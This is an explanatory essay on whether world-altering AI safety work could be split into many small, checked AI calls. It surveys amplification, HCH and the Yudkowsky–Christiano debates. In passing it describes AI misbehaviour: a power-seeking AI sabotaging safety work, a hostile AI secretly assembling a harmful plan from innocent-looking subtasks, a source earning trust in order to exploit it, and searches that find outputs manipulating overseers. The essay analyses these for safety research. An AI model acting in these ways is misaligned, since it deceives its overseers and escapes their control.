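# Splitting world-altering tasks into many small, checked AI subtasks

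## Why anyone would split a world-altering task into small checked pieces

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks, giving these to separate workers or separate runs of an AI model, and combining the answers. Engineers routinely do this to save effort. In AI safety, the hope is that many limited AI calls, each supervised and given a small piece, could together do work powerful enough to end the period in which advanced AI threatens everyone. Nobody would then have to build and trust one AI able to do all of it alone. Critics answer that such work needs a single mind that understands the whole, and that splitting it up makes it either impossible or unsafe.

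### The acute risk period and the act that would end it

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. The idea was central to the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In the notes to its appeal for donations, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. People would need a stable stretch of time to work out what future they want, and they cannot have it while a catastrophe might arrive at any moment, so the acute risk period has to end first. MIRI thought that ending it would take some new technology, and that the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have early AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can think about as broadly as a person) develop it. It assumed that a fairly small set of concrete science and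 engineering tasks would be enough. That assumption makes decomposition tempting, since a list of engineering tasks looks like something one can divide into smaller pieces.

MIRI's main focus was technical research until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025). It now mostly warns the public and policymakers about the race to build superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

A pivotal act is an action that changes the world enough to end the acute risk period. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in a wiki on alignment theory (the study of how to make an AI's aims match what its developers intend), instead defines it as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, but notes that by 2021 researchers mostly meant events that settle a win or make one drastically more likely. The term deliberately excludes achievements such as curing cancer or making a billion dollars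 on the stock market, because AI developers would carry on afterwards exactly as before. The entry compares the situation to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, where the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones ruinous. A card that raises the chance that the ace is red from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal.

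A weak pivotal act would be a pivotal act that an AI too limited to be dangerous could carry out. If one existed, the problem would be much easier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" that none exists.

Yudkowsky argues that stopping every other developer on Earth from building a dangerous AI means overcoming people about as capable as those trying to stop them. If the careful side could do that unaided, it could do so today. It must therefore rely on an AI that finds plans its operators could not have found, and he holds that any AI able to do that is no longer safe merely by being weak. He extended the argument to checking, since operators who read a plan cannot foresee its effects if it works because of facts they do not know. If people could fully verify an output that would save the world, that output would be another "weak pivotal act", a world-saving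 act by an AI too weak to be dangerous, and he thinks none exist. He also guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to, so a safe system that does modest good and leaves those others alone does not solve the problem.

Yudkowsky wrote at one point in the essay that weak pivotal acts do not exist, and at another that none are known even though people have looked for them. He can support only the second, weaker claim, because his evidence is an unsuccessful search and an argument for expecting it to fail. He also said explicitly that he was not claiming the problem was impossible to solve in principle, only that nobody was on course to solve it in the time available and on the first serious attempt.

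Several people rejected the framing. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems could well disempower humanity deliberately, but denied that any particular act has to be pivotal for the risk to fall a great deal. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch proposed that several states and companies might each carry out part of a world-changing measure, which he thought would be safer than one laboratory planning to impose it alone. Joe Carlsmith called the same idea a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" in *AI for AI safety* (2025). A commenter on Critch's post pointed out that a project can become less likely to cause a disaster itself but, because it is slow, more likely to be overtaken by somebody else's.

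Critch and Carlsmith divide the act among many actors and many separate improvements, whereas decomposition here means dividing the thinking. A powerful AI working alone might produce each of a thousand separate improvements, and a million tiny AI calls might together produce a single enormous engineering project. Decomposition is of interest because it could keep every worker small while leaving the act as large as Yudkowsky says it must be.

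### Four tasks that might be big enough

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is burning every GPU in the world, the chips used to train AI. He said he did not advocate this and offered it as a placeholder that somewhat overstates the power a real pivotal act would need. Carrying it out would be a molecular engineering task. Someone would have to design machines smaller than cells, predict how they behave in surroundings nobody controls, and get them right in very few trials, because the rest of the world would notice a failed attempt.

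Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. In Arbital's version, an AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that one calendar year gives each of them ten thousand years to work on alignment without hurry. This would require a long experimental programme of brain scanning, mapping neural wiring, experimenting on animals, and finding some way to judge whether the copy thinks like the original. The researchers might still fail, but Arbital counts the upload as pivotal because it would greatly improve their chances.

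Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research is the most important use of AI labour for safety. AIs would produce ideas about making AI safe, criticise them, run informative experiments and interpret the results. In such open-ended research, choosing the question is much of the work, and a wrong answer can look right. He wrote another essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, about how it could go wrong.

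Broad cyber defence would use AI to find and repair flaws in the world's software before attackers, human or AI, exploit them. The work is vast but divides into fairly separate pieces. Carlsmith suggests that AI labour could change the whole world's baseline security through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. OpenAI's *AI policy window* discusses a related idea from Greg Brockman, the company's president, who describes a "defenders window", a limited time in which frontier AI can help defenders before strong offensive capabilities spread. Of the four tasks, this one looks easiest to split but least certain to be pivotal. Secure software makes it harder for a rogue AI to escape or seize computers, but it doesn't stop anyone from training a dangerous AI on their own hardware. Carlsmith adds that better security has a strategic downside, since some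 proposals for restraining reckless developers depend on being able to sabotage them.

### What each call would look like

A call is one run of an AI model, which takes in text and returns an answer. In the proposal, each call is short, receives only the information its subtask requires, and has no goal that continues after the answer. Its output must be something a person or a program can check. In the cyber case, one call might receive a single function from a program and a statement of what it should do, and return a proof that the two agree. A proof checker, which is a small and well-understood program, accepts or rejects the proof, after which the call is over and its working memory is gone.

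Carlsmith lists three basic objections to using AI for safety work, and splitting the work into small calls helps with each. The first is that people may be unable to tell good work from bad, but a short answer to a narrow question is easier to judge than a two-hundred-page design. The second is that a power-seeking AI may sabotage safety work in particular, but an AI that sees only one function has little evidence of whether the job serves safety or anything else. The third is that an AI capable enough to help may also be able to take over, but a call that lasts a few minutes, with no internet access or money, gives it few ways to try.

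Carlsmith also describes a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AIs can transform safety work but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. He leaves open whether this range exists, and notes that AIs might become able to disempower humanity before they are able to help. Precautions can widen the range, and splitting a task into small, checked pieces would be one such precaution, because the models working on the pieces could be stronger than any that people would risk using on the whole problem.

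MIRI wanted the first AGI to have the bare minimum of capabilities, because each extra capability is one more thing to align and one more thing that can fail. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, found that readers took this as permission to skimp on safety. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, he replied that a good plan should work, or fail safely, even if the system turns out a lot smarter than intended. This standard is hard to meet with small calls, because ending a call erases its notes but leaves the trained model unchanged, so any bad disposition in the model is present in every call that follows. A design that is safe only because no call ever works out what the larger job is would not meet Bensinger's standard.

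### Tree, relay, pipeline

One way to divide a job is as a tree. A worker who receives a question breaks it into smaller questions, passes those down, and builds an answer from the replies. The workers below may do the same. For example, a builder pricing a house asks an electrician and a roofer for quotes, the roofer asks a timber merchant, and the builder combines the quotes into one figure for the customer. Most of the theory is about trees, including amplification, in which a model gains ability by delegating subquestions to copies of itself, and HCH, an idealized, infinitely deep tree with a person at every node.

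In a relay, workers take short turns at the same job and leave notes for whoever comes next. Nurses do this at every change of shift. No nurse is there for a patient's whole illness, yet the treatment has to make sense from admission to discharge, which depends on how well the notes and handovers pass on what matters.

In a pipeline, the work passes through fixed stages, each with its own specialist. For example, a publisher sends a foreign novel to a translator, then to an editor, a typesetter and a proofreader. The proofreader reads only the typeset English pages, so she can catch a misspelt name but not a sentence that the translator misunderstood, unless it reads oddly.

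Her difficulty comes from the subtask interface, which is everything a worker is told and passes on. Anything the interface leaves out is lost to the other workers. Real systems mix the three shapes, and all of them need an integrator, a person or system, such as the builder or the publisher, that chooses the split, reconciles the pieces and judges the result. If the integrator has to understand the entire job to divide it well, the work still depends on the one powerful mind that decomposition was meant to avoid. Advocates of unified cognition, in which a single continuous process considers the whole problem, expect this to happen with any task that matters.

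### Two claims that need separate evidence

Supporters of the proposal make two claims. The capability claim is that enough small calls, suitably arranged, can produce the molecular design or the alignment result. The safety claim is that checking the pieces makes the whole safe. People on both sides conflate the two, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for both.

Small pieces can add up to a large task, but checking each piece does not make the whole safe. Suppose a criminal wants to get a large sum of cash into the banking system, and has thirty people each deposit an amount too small to trigger a report. Each teller correctly finds nothing wrong with the deposit in front of them. Yudkowsky's best-known catastrophe scenario has the same structure. A hostile AI orders proteins from ordinary commercial laboratories and pays someone who doesn't know their purpose to mix them.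 Each person does a small, innocent-looking job, and only the AI knows the whole plan.

Arbital describes the opposite case, an AI sealed off so thoroughly that it can only submit formal proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand. A machine verifies each proof and then discards it, so the only information that leaves the box is that the theorem is provable. This checking is about as tight as it could be, but nobody has found a way to save the world by learning that certain preselected theorems have proofs. Arbital allows that a reader might still think of one. Until someone does, the claim that this system is safe holds, but the claim that it can do enough to save the world fails.

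In its 2017 notes, MIRI wanted developers to be able to explain both what problem each part of an AGI was solving and why the parts were safe and effective when they interacted.

Yudkowsky's argument about checking challenges the two claims together. He would say that overseers who can follow every piece and see how the pieces combine could have done the work themselves, and that approval from overseers who cannot is worth little. The usual answer is that checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. A program can verify in seconds a proof that took years to discover, and whoever runs the program need not follow the proof. This answer applies to a good part of cyber defence, where people can specify in advance what counts as success, although they still have to get the specification right. It applies to much less of molecular engineering, because no check on a written design can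 settle what the device will do in the open air.

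## What an ideal tree of short human consultations could solve

Most of the theory about decomposition grew out of iterated amplification (also called iterated distillation and amplification), a training scheme that Paul Christiano developed between about 2016 and 2018. He wanted a way to train AI on work that no person can do or even judge, such as designing a transit system or securing a large computer network. Developers usually train a model on examples or grades from people, but people can't provide either for this kind of work. Developers then tend to use something easy to measure, such as user satisfaction, and a model that optimizes hard enough for that measure may learn to manipulate users. Christiano's scheme instead builds the training signal from smaller questions that people can answer.

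### Amplification and distillation

Suppose a person has one hour to name the largest risks in a hundred-page engineering design. She can't read it all, but she can run several copies of a model that answers questions. She asks one copy what the design assumes about temperature and another what happens if a pump stops. Each copy reads only the pages it needs, and she writes her answer from the replies. This is called amplification, and she and the copies together should do better than she or any one copy would alone.

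The next step is distillation, in which the developers train the model to give, in a single step, the answer that the whole group reached. The improved model then becomes her assistant and the cycle repeats. In the first round the model can't help yet, so she answers only the questions she can manage unaided, and the model learns those answers. In the next round she can rely on the model for those and attempt something slightly harder. OpenAI, where Christiano then worked, described people breaking up each new level of task into pieces that models from the previous level could already solve.

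If she consults two copies of the model each time and every imitation is perfect, the model does the work of one person after the first round, three after the second, seven after the third and 2ⁿ − 1 after n rounds. After twenty rounds, it would do the work of more than a million people.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried the loop on five small algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model was given a rule that sends each of 64 positions to another position, and had to find where a given position ends up after up to 64 applications. A worker can split this by asking where half the applications lead, and then where the other half lead from there. In another, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. Amplification solved all five. It was at worst modestly slower than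 training on the correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, which is encouraging if the examples have to come from experts.

In these experiments, though, a hand-written program split the tasks. The results showed that the training loop works when somebody already knows a good way to split a task. Christiano and colleagues said the results gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

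Distillation also matters for the safety claim. The developers use the tree of questions only to produce training data, then discard it. The finished model may reach its answers by a different route, and Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the whole. But this leaves the developers with one capable model whose reasoning nobody has checked piece by piece. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a partial remedy in which the amplified group inspects the model at intervals during training. Developers could also skip distillation and run the whole tree for every question, which would keep each step on record but take much more computation.

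### HCH and the factored cognition hypothesis

To see how far the scheme could go, Christiano imagined an ideal machine that answers every question exactly as a particular person would if that person could consult the machine. The person can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Nobody could build it, but it is the limit that amplification would approach if every round of distillation were perfect.

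Ought, a nonprofit that set out to test these ideas, reached the same limit in a different way in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A person, H, has a short time to work on a problem x. One way to get more thinking is the relay, in which H is called several times in a row and each call receives the notes from the one before. Ought wrote three such calls as H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))), where the innermost call happens first and the number is how many calls remain. The other way is to let H call further copies of H, which can make calls of their own, up to some total. Removing the cap on that total gives HCH.

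The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can do hard thinking by recursively splitting it into small, self-contained subtasks. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives a short version, in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Christiano's scheme needs a bolder assumption, that there is a threshold of general ability above which a person with unlimited time, unlimited memory and equally able assistants could eventually solve anything that any intelligence could solve. Computers make this plausible, since a cheap one with enough time and memory can run any program that an expensive one can. Whether human thinking has such a threshold is an empirical question. Mathematical proof can cover only the case where simple, reliable algorithms replace the people.

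### Two million trivial calls

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows as the input gets longer. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses an algorithm of this kind to represent a person who can reliably do a reasonable amount of work and no more. If the person only has to check a proposed answer, the class of solvable problems widens from P to NP.

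PSPACE is probably wider still. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues' examples are playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns and counting exactly how many primes lie below some enormous number.

The standard PSPACE problem is to decide whether a fully quantified logical formula is true. Each variable is either true or false, and comes with the words "for every" or "there is". For example, "for every x there is a y that differs from x" is true, because y can be the opposite of x, but "there is a y that differs from every x" is false.

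A worker given a formula with 20 variables asks one copy to judge it with the first variable set to true, and another copy to judge it with that variable set to false. If the variable came with "for every", the worker answers yes only when both replies are yes. If it came with "there is", one yes is enough. The copies do the same with the second variable, and so on. After 20 levels, every variable has a value, and the workers at the bottom check whether the formula is true.

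The tree has one worker at the top, two below, then four, and so on down to 1,048,576 at the bottom, for a total of 2²¹ − 1, or 2,097,151, calls. Each worker only fills in a value, evaluates a finished statement or combines two replies, and no message is longer than the formula with its list of values. The top worker learns whether the formula is true, but no worker sees the full reasoning, which is spread over all the calls. A single clerk taking one second per call could play every part in about 24 days, keeping notes only on the current branch, which is never more than 21 questions deep. Such a tree can solve any problem in PSPACE because every PSPACE problem can be translated into a formula of this kind, and the tree's depth and messages stay small even though the number of calls grows exponentially.

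Debate can solve the same class of problems with less work from the judge, because two AIs argue down one branch and the judge examines only where it ends. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, though the debaters still have to know which branch to take.

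### Deeper trees and pointers

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger worked out how much HCH could solve under the same kind of idealisation. In his proof, each worker receives the full contents of a computer's memory, carries out one step of its program, and passes the altered contents to the next worker. Each message must be short enough to read, so the method covers only computers with a modest amount of memory, and the problems it can solve are again those in PSPACE.

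He soon found that he had underestimated what HCH could solve. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, workers answer questions about the memory instead of passing it along. A worker might be asked which symbol is in a certain memory cell at step one million, and work it out from a few answers about the step before. Even a huge step number takes few digits to write, so the questions stay short while the chain of questions runs back through an exponential number of steps. HCH can therefore solve everything in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The formula needed a tree 20 levels deep, but this method needs a level for every step the program runs, which HCH allows because its depth is unlimited.

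Workers without a shared memory would need a huge number of calls to do this, because most questions about one step lead to two or three about the step before, so the number of calls more than doubles each time. For a program that runs for only a thousand steps, the number of calls would be more than three hundred digits long. But only about a million of the questions are different, so workers who kept a shared list of answers would need to work out each one only once. The list doesn't add to the problems that HCH can solve in principle, but it makes some of them practical to solve.

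Pointers do expand what HCH can solve. A pointer is a short reference, like a library shelf mark, to a text that may be too long to send and may contain pointers of its own. The worker follows it and opens only the passage they need. Hubinger used pointers to store the computer's memory as a chain of linked cells, so that a worker could change one symbol and pass on a reference to the rest. Memory can then grow without limit, and HCH can answer every question in R, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer could settle given unlimited time and storage. Researchers call this version strong HCH and the version without pointers weak HCH.

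Pointers also weaken one of the safeguards of small calls, because an overseer reading a call's input would see a reference instead of the material itself and would have to follow it to learn what the worker was handling. All of Hubinger's constructions, with or without pointers, also put the workers in the bank tellers' position, since each could correctly carry out one step of a dangerous AI's program without knowing what it was for. Yudkowsky raised this objection with Christiano, asking how people who understood only algebra could invent an advanced method for training neural networks except by blindly operating a machine that understood it for them.

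### What the proofs take for granted

Hubinger assumed a person who reliably solves every problem in P, a model of unlimited power, and training that has reached its optimum. He saw his proofs as something like analogies, useful for comparing proposals, and Irving and colleagues had given the same warning about their own.

Real workers make mistakes, and the 20-variable tree has so many calls that an error rate of one in a million would produce about two errors on average. Some errors would do no harm because another branch already determines the result, but an error in the final step always reverses the answer. Taking a majority vote among several copies of the same person removes random slips, but not a mistake that every copy makes.

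The resources required are just as unrealistic. Each added variable doubles the size of the tree, so a formula with 100 variables would take about 2.5 × 10³⁰ calls. At a billion calls a second, that would take thousands of times the age of the universe. Computers do solve many formulas of that size, but by exploiting structure in each formula that the simple splitting rule doesn't use.

P is also an odd model of a human. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, whereas a person has limited time and patience. A commenter on Hubinger's post said they could solve small logic puzzles of a type that becomes intractable as the puzzles grow, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P.

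Another commenter argued that the strength of the result undermines its use for safety. The perfectly trained systems in the proofs would solve problems far outside P, and nobody can build a machine that does this in practice. Existing safety arguments for these schemes are about those perfectly trained systems, so they don't establish that real ones are safe. Hubinger agreed with the gist but didn't think it was necessarily bad news. He replied that researchers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

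The most important gap for the capability claim is how to split the task. In a logical formula, the grammar determines how to divide the work, because each worker just takes the next variable and nobody has to judge which subquestions are worth asking. A molecular machine or an open problem in alignment has no such grammar. Theorists still simplify in this way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, represents human judgement as an oracle that returns a 0 or a 1 for any question.

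### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Alex Zhu wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu tested those views against the case of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results and was famous for flashes of insight he couldn't explain.

In one story, Ramanujan was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find the house for which the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. A tree of workers could solve this. Such a house exists exactly when n(n + 1)/2 is a square number, so 451 workers could each test one value of n, and the worker testing 288 would report house 204. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, an expression with fractions nested inside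 fractions, which gives the solutions for streets of every length. He said he had known as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, and had only asked himself which one. The workers would have found one of infinitely many solutions, but not the pattern behind them.

Zhu accepted that people who reason in explicit steps can check Ramanujan's results, because later mathematicians have verified most of them, but he doubted that such people could have come up with the results.

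The question matters for safety as well as capability because of a property that Christiano defined in *Towards formalizing universality*. If a tree of people is to oversee a model, the model must not know anything useful that the tree can't work out, or it could use that knowledge against them. Christiano therefore wanted the tree to be better informed than any simpler computation. To find out what the tree believes, one asks it. To find out what a computation believes, one may use any reasonable method, such as assuming that a chess program wants to win and inferring its beliefs from its moves. The tree's beliefs dominate the computation's if, for every quantity X,

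E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here E₁ stands for the tree's estimates, E₂ for the computation's, E for the expectations of an outside observer, and Φ for any simple fact the observer might learn about the two sets of estimates. Suppose the observer learns that the tree estimates a bridge's chance of failing at 2% and the computation estimates it at 30%. If the tree dominates the computation, the observer still expects about a 2% chance, because the observer believes the tree's estimate already takes into account any information behind the computation's. A question-answering system is universal if it dominates every computation when given comparable resources, and Christiano hoped that it would need only slightly more resources than the computation itself.

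A program that predicts well by reasoning from a few rules looks manageable, because the people in the tree can test the rules against past data and then follow the reasoning themselves. A program that simulates, atom by atom, a room with two people in it is harder. The information about them is encoded in the motion of atoms, and the people in the tree have to discover how to translate it.

Ramanujan's intuition might be harder still. One commenter suggested in reply to Zhu that the tree would have to reverse-engineer the intuition, which could first require new theory about how to reason under mathematical uncertainty. The work required might grow much faster than the work in the original thinking, contrary to Christiano's hope. The same commenter noted that overseers who understood everything a model learned would in effect be programming it by hand, one small change at a time, and that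 ordinary programming methods would probably be more efficient. Another reply was that the tree could label as problematic any computation it failed to understand within its budget, which would protect the safety claim but mean giving up on Ramanujan's intuition.

Another reply was that Ramanujan's thinking was not entirely different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so anyone able to imitate today's best could imitate him too. This may well be right, but the insight would still come from a single worker. The reply supports the power of imitation, but does little to show that splitting a problem among ordinary workers can replace insight.

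Defenders of universality also pointed out that a tree may use an intuition because it has proved reliable. A worker can ask whether Ramanujan's past claims turned out to be true, find that they nearly always did, and trust the next one. This check fails if the source of the intuitions gives true answers only to earn trust that it plans to exploit later. Its record would look just like Ramanujan's, so the overseers would need to know what was going on inside it.

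Christiano himself didn't expect a tree to be universal if its workers could receive arbitrarily complex inputs, because people are likely to behave badly when faced with strange enough material. He preferred to restrict each person to a small range of inputs that they could handle sensibly, but he recognised that this would remove from the tree any knowledge and skills that people can use only when they see a lot at once. Small inputs make the calls easy to oversee, but they may also leave the tree without the understanding needed to check what it is supposed to check.

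## The argument that powerful work needs one coherent mind

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote up his objections to Christiano's scheme, and Christiano added replies between the paragraphs. Christiano had earlier asked him to name something that a large group of amplified workers could not do. Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment, which is still the most concrete version of the claim that many workers doing small tasks cannot divide among themselves the understanding that a hard problem requires.

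### Inventing an algorithm one day at a time

The workers are copies of one clever agent. Each copy starts out knowing arithmetic, can get as far as understanding algebra within a day, and then stops running for good. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Training goes faster when the method accounts for how the slope of the error changes in every direction. The full table of these changes, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of adjustable numbers in the network, so a network with a million such numbers has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization calculates the table's effect along one direction at a time, which takes little computation, and combines a series of these results into a good step without ever writing the table down.

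Yudkowsky ruled out having the copies blindly run the program of a larger mind that understands calculus, which the workers in Hubinger's proofs could do. He compared workers who do this to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

He chose Hessian-free optimization because he could think of no everyday comparison for it. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor could explain the algorithm well enough for someone without calculus to use it in an engineering design. Even if such a metaphor existed, someone without calculus would be very unlikely to invent it. He admitted that the example was slightly out of date, since nobody used the method any more.

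Christiano's own plans set the one-day limit, because nobody could collect enough training examples of people at work if each example took a month. Yudkowsky also understood that the first workers would be less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever discover fire or invent the wheel.

Christiano's model for amplification was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in which a network learns to predict the result of a search through possible moves and then improves the next search. Yudkowsky replied that this works because the search keeps finding better moves the longer it runs, and because the rules of Go determine who has won. He asked Christiano to imagine a network whose moves improve a little when it runs for longer and then stop improving. A second network that learned to imitate the moves the first one finds after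 running longer would reach the same limit sooner but not pass it. Amplification can therefore go no further than the original worker would go with unlimited time. Christiano agreed but thought the objection was weak, because he expected people, even those with only a short time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions that matter.

Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and he wanted to settle it by finding simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and trying them. He would not attempt Hessian-free optimization, since inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, though he thought amplification could manage things that looked harder to him. He didn't know Yudkowsky's view well enough to tell which tasks Yudkowsky would consider harder. That is an obstacle, because an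 experiment can only settle the dispute if both sides say beforehand which tasks they expect amplification to fail at.

### Four premises

The challenge comes down to four premises:

1. A worker who starts from arithmetic and has one day gets no further than algebra.
2. Notes from other workers cannot bring anyone from arithmetic to calculus within that day.
3. Nobody can invent Hessian-free optimization without understanding calculus.
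4. A group can reach an idea that none of its members understands only by blindly running a larger mind that does understand it.

If all four are true, the copies must either fail or become the dog at the computer. In the second case, Yudkowsky also worried about a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", in which the workers' good intentions would have no influence on what the group did.

The thought experiment starts from arithmetic, but a call to a language model starts with whatever the model learned in training, including many calculus textbooks. An equally hard challenge for today's models would be to invent something as far beyond their training as calculus is beyond arithmetic, with each call limited to the text it can handle at once. Using knowledgeable workers makes the invention more likely, but it also removes part of the appeal of small calls, because a worker who knows most of science is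 limited only in its time and its instructions.

Notes can take a group further than the second premise suggests. A worker who knows algebra can ask how steeply the curve y = x² rises between x and a nearby point x + h, and work out that

((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

The next day another worker reads this and notices that the answer gets as close to 2x as one likes when h is small enough. This worker gives the result a name and does the same for x³. A third starts with the name and a short table, and asks what happens when one applies the rule twice. Through notes like these, workers can build up a concept, here the derivative, that none of them had at the start.

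The notes may take too long to read. Learning is much faster than discovery, but even with good teachers a student needs hundreds of hours to learn calculus and linear algebra. If the best possible explanation of an idea takes more than a day to absorb, no worker who has only one day can understand it, and adding more workers doesn't help.

Workers can get around part of this by using results they don't understand, as sailors once used tables of logarithms. Hessian-free optimization divides fairly well this way. One procedure gives the curvature along any chosen direction, and another finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface using only such measurements. Someone who knows what each procedure does, but not why it works, can see that the first could supply the measurements for the second. Different people did in fact develop the method in steps. Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel published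 the second procedure in 1952, Barak Pearlmutter published a fast and exact version of the first in 1994, and James Martens used the combination to train deep networks in 2010.

All of these people had studied mathematics for years, though, and Martens knew enough about neural networks to see that the combination was worth trying. Joining two finished procedures is fairly easy, but the integrator first has to realise which two to ask for, and black boxes do little to reduce that work.

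Science is a similar case, since no scientist lives long enough to rediscover physics, but each generation can add to it by learning from the books of the last. Nate Soares, who was running MIRI when he criticised a series of safety proposals in July 2022, remarked that a huge share of modern human abilities is stored in culture and textbooks instead of in genes. He was arguing that an AI could pick up abilities in the same way without picking up good aims, but his remark also supports the idea that people can use writing to build up more ability than anyone could develop in one life. However, a physicist may study for twenty years before adding anything new, and can then work for another forty, while a one-day worker has to catch up and contribute before the evening. The growth of science shows that short lives are enough if they are longer than the time it takes to reach the frontier, but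 it gives no reason to think a day is long enough.

The third premise, that invention requires understanding, is false in some cases. Evolution produced the eye without understanding optics. Workers could likewise generate thousands of variations on a training method, run each one and keep whichever reduces the error fastest. Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of blind search, and expected it to find outputs that manipulate the workers if their approval decides which variations survive. A measured result, such as a network's error on new data, is harder to manipulate than a person's opinion. Blind search is therefore a real alternative where an easy and trustworthy measurement exists, as it does for training methods, but a poor one for alignment research, where nobody has such a measurement.

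The last premise leaves out partial understanding. An engineer who knows one component well, knows what the neighbouring components need from it, and has a rough idea of the rest falls between a person who grasps the whole and a dog pressing buttons. Yudkowsky came close to granting this when he wrote that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos would ease the difficulty somewhat and could do nice things. His challenge is strong against workers with very little knowledge and time, but much weaker against a large number of well-educated workers who have weeks, and it does little to establish how much knowledge and time between those two cases would be enough.

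### Steering a project through surprises

Yudkowsky developed his other argument, which is about planning, in conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, beginning on 5 September 2021. They started from the difference between shallow problem-solving, which applies patterns that fit a familiar kind of problem, and deep problem-solving, which still works when the problem is new. Shah (2022), an alignment researcher who summarized the dialogue for his newsletter, set out the argument as follows. An AI that performs a pivotal act has to produce plans that change much of the world. The simplest way to get such plans is what Yudkowsky calls consequentialist reasoning, a general process that searches for actions that would bring about a desired result. Selecting an AI for impressive plans selects for this process but doesn't determine which results the AI aims for, and surviving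 and gaining power help with most aims.

When Shah sent him a draft, Yudkowsky asked him not to call this his main argument. He explained in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) that he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have stressed other things if asked different questions.

The planning argument is a problem for decomposition because long projects go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. Suppose a team designing a molecular machine has planned 200 experiments, and the fortieth shows that the chosen material falls apart in water. A worker assigned only to prepare experiment 41 can do it perfectly and achieve nothing. Someone has to remember what the experiments were for, see which of the remaining 160 have become pointless, and think of better ones. Surprises like this will keep happening, so something has to keep track of the goal from beginning to end. Yudkowsky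 would add that the danger is in the search for a plan that works, so it remains even if the planner can't act and people carry out the plan step by step.

Tracking a goal doesn't obviously require a mind that runs continuously. A new model call each morning could read the goal, the latest results and the current plan, then revise the plan. Many language-model agents already work roughly like this. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as a learned core attached to an ordinary program, with the task's state and the rules for handling it kept outside the model. In a brain, by contrast, prediction is part of layers of feedback that the consequences of action constantly correct. According to the paper, separating the model from the program makes agents easier to build from existing parts and to govern, but can also make them oversensitive and create bottlenecks.

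The algebra workers faced the same bottleneck. To revise the plan, a single call must be able to learn from the notes why the project chose this material and what depends on it. A written goal and a series of short calls can guide the project if the notes are good enough. But if the planning depends on many half-formed impressions that nobody wrote down, the new call will produce a sensible-looking plan that repeats an old mistake. The planning argument therefore gives less independent support to unified cognition than it seems to, because much of it rests on the same doubt about what notes can convey.

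In a second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to Ngo's doubt that powerful work needs as much consequentialist reasoning as Yudkowsky thought. Yudkowsky held that people are far from perfect consequentialists, but can steer the future only to the extent that something in their thinking resembles consequentialism. He compared the objection to saying that people can't draw accurate maps by updating on evidence because they don't follow the laws of probability exactly. On this view, a group of narrow workers that ended the acute risk period would have to contain the same pattern somewhere, even if nobody could point to it.

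In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo pointed out that AI systems have met several of the field's "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less general ability than people had expected. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's feeling, including Yudkowsky's, that a task obviously needs a general mind. But chess has fixed rules, a fully visible position and a clear definition of winning. A project to secure the world against dangerous AI has none of these, so the record in chess is better evidence that such intuitions are unreliable than that the project could succeed without a general mind.

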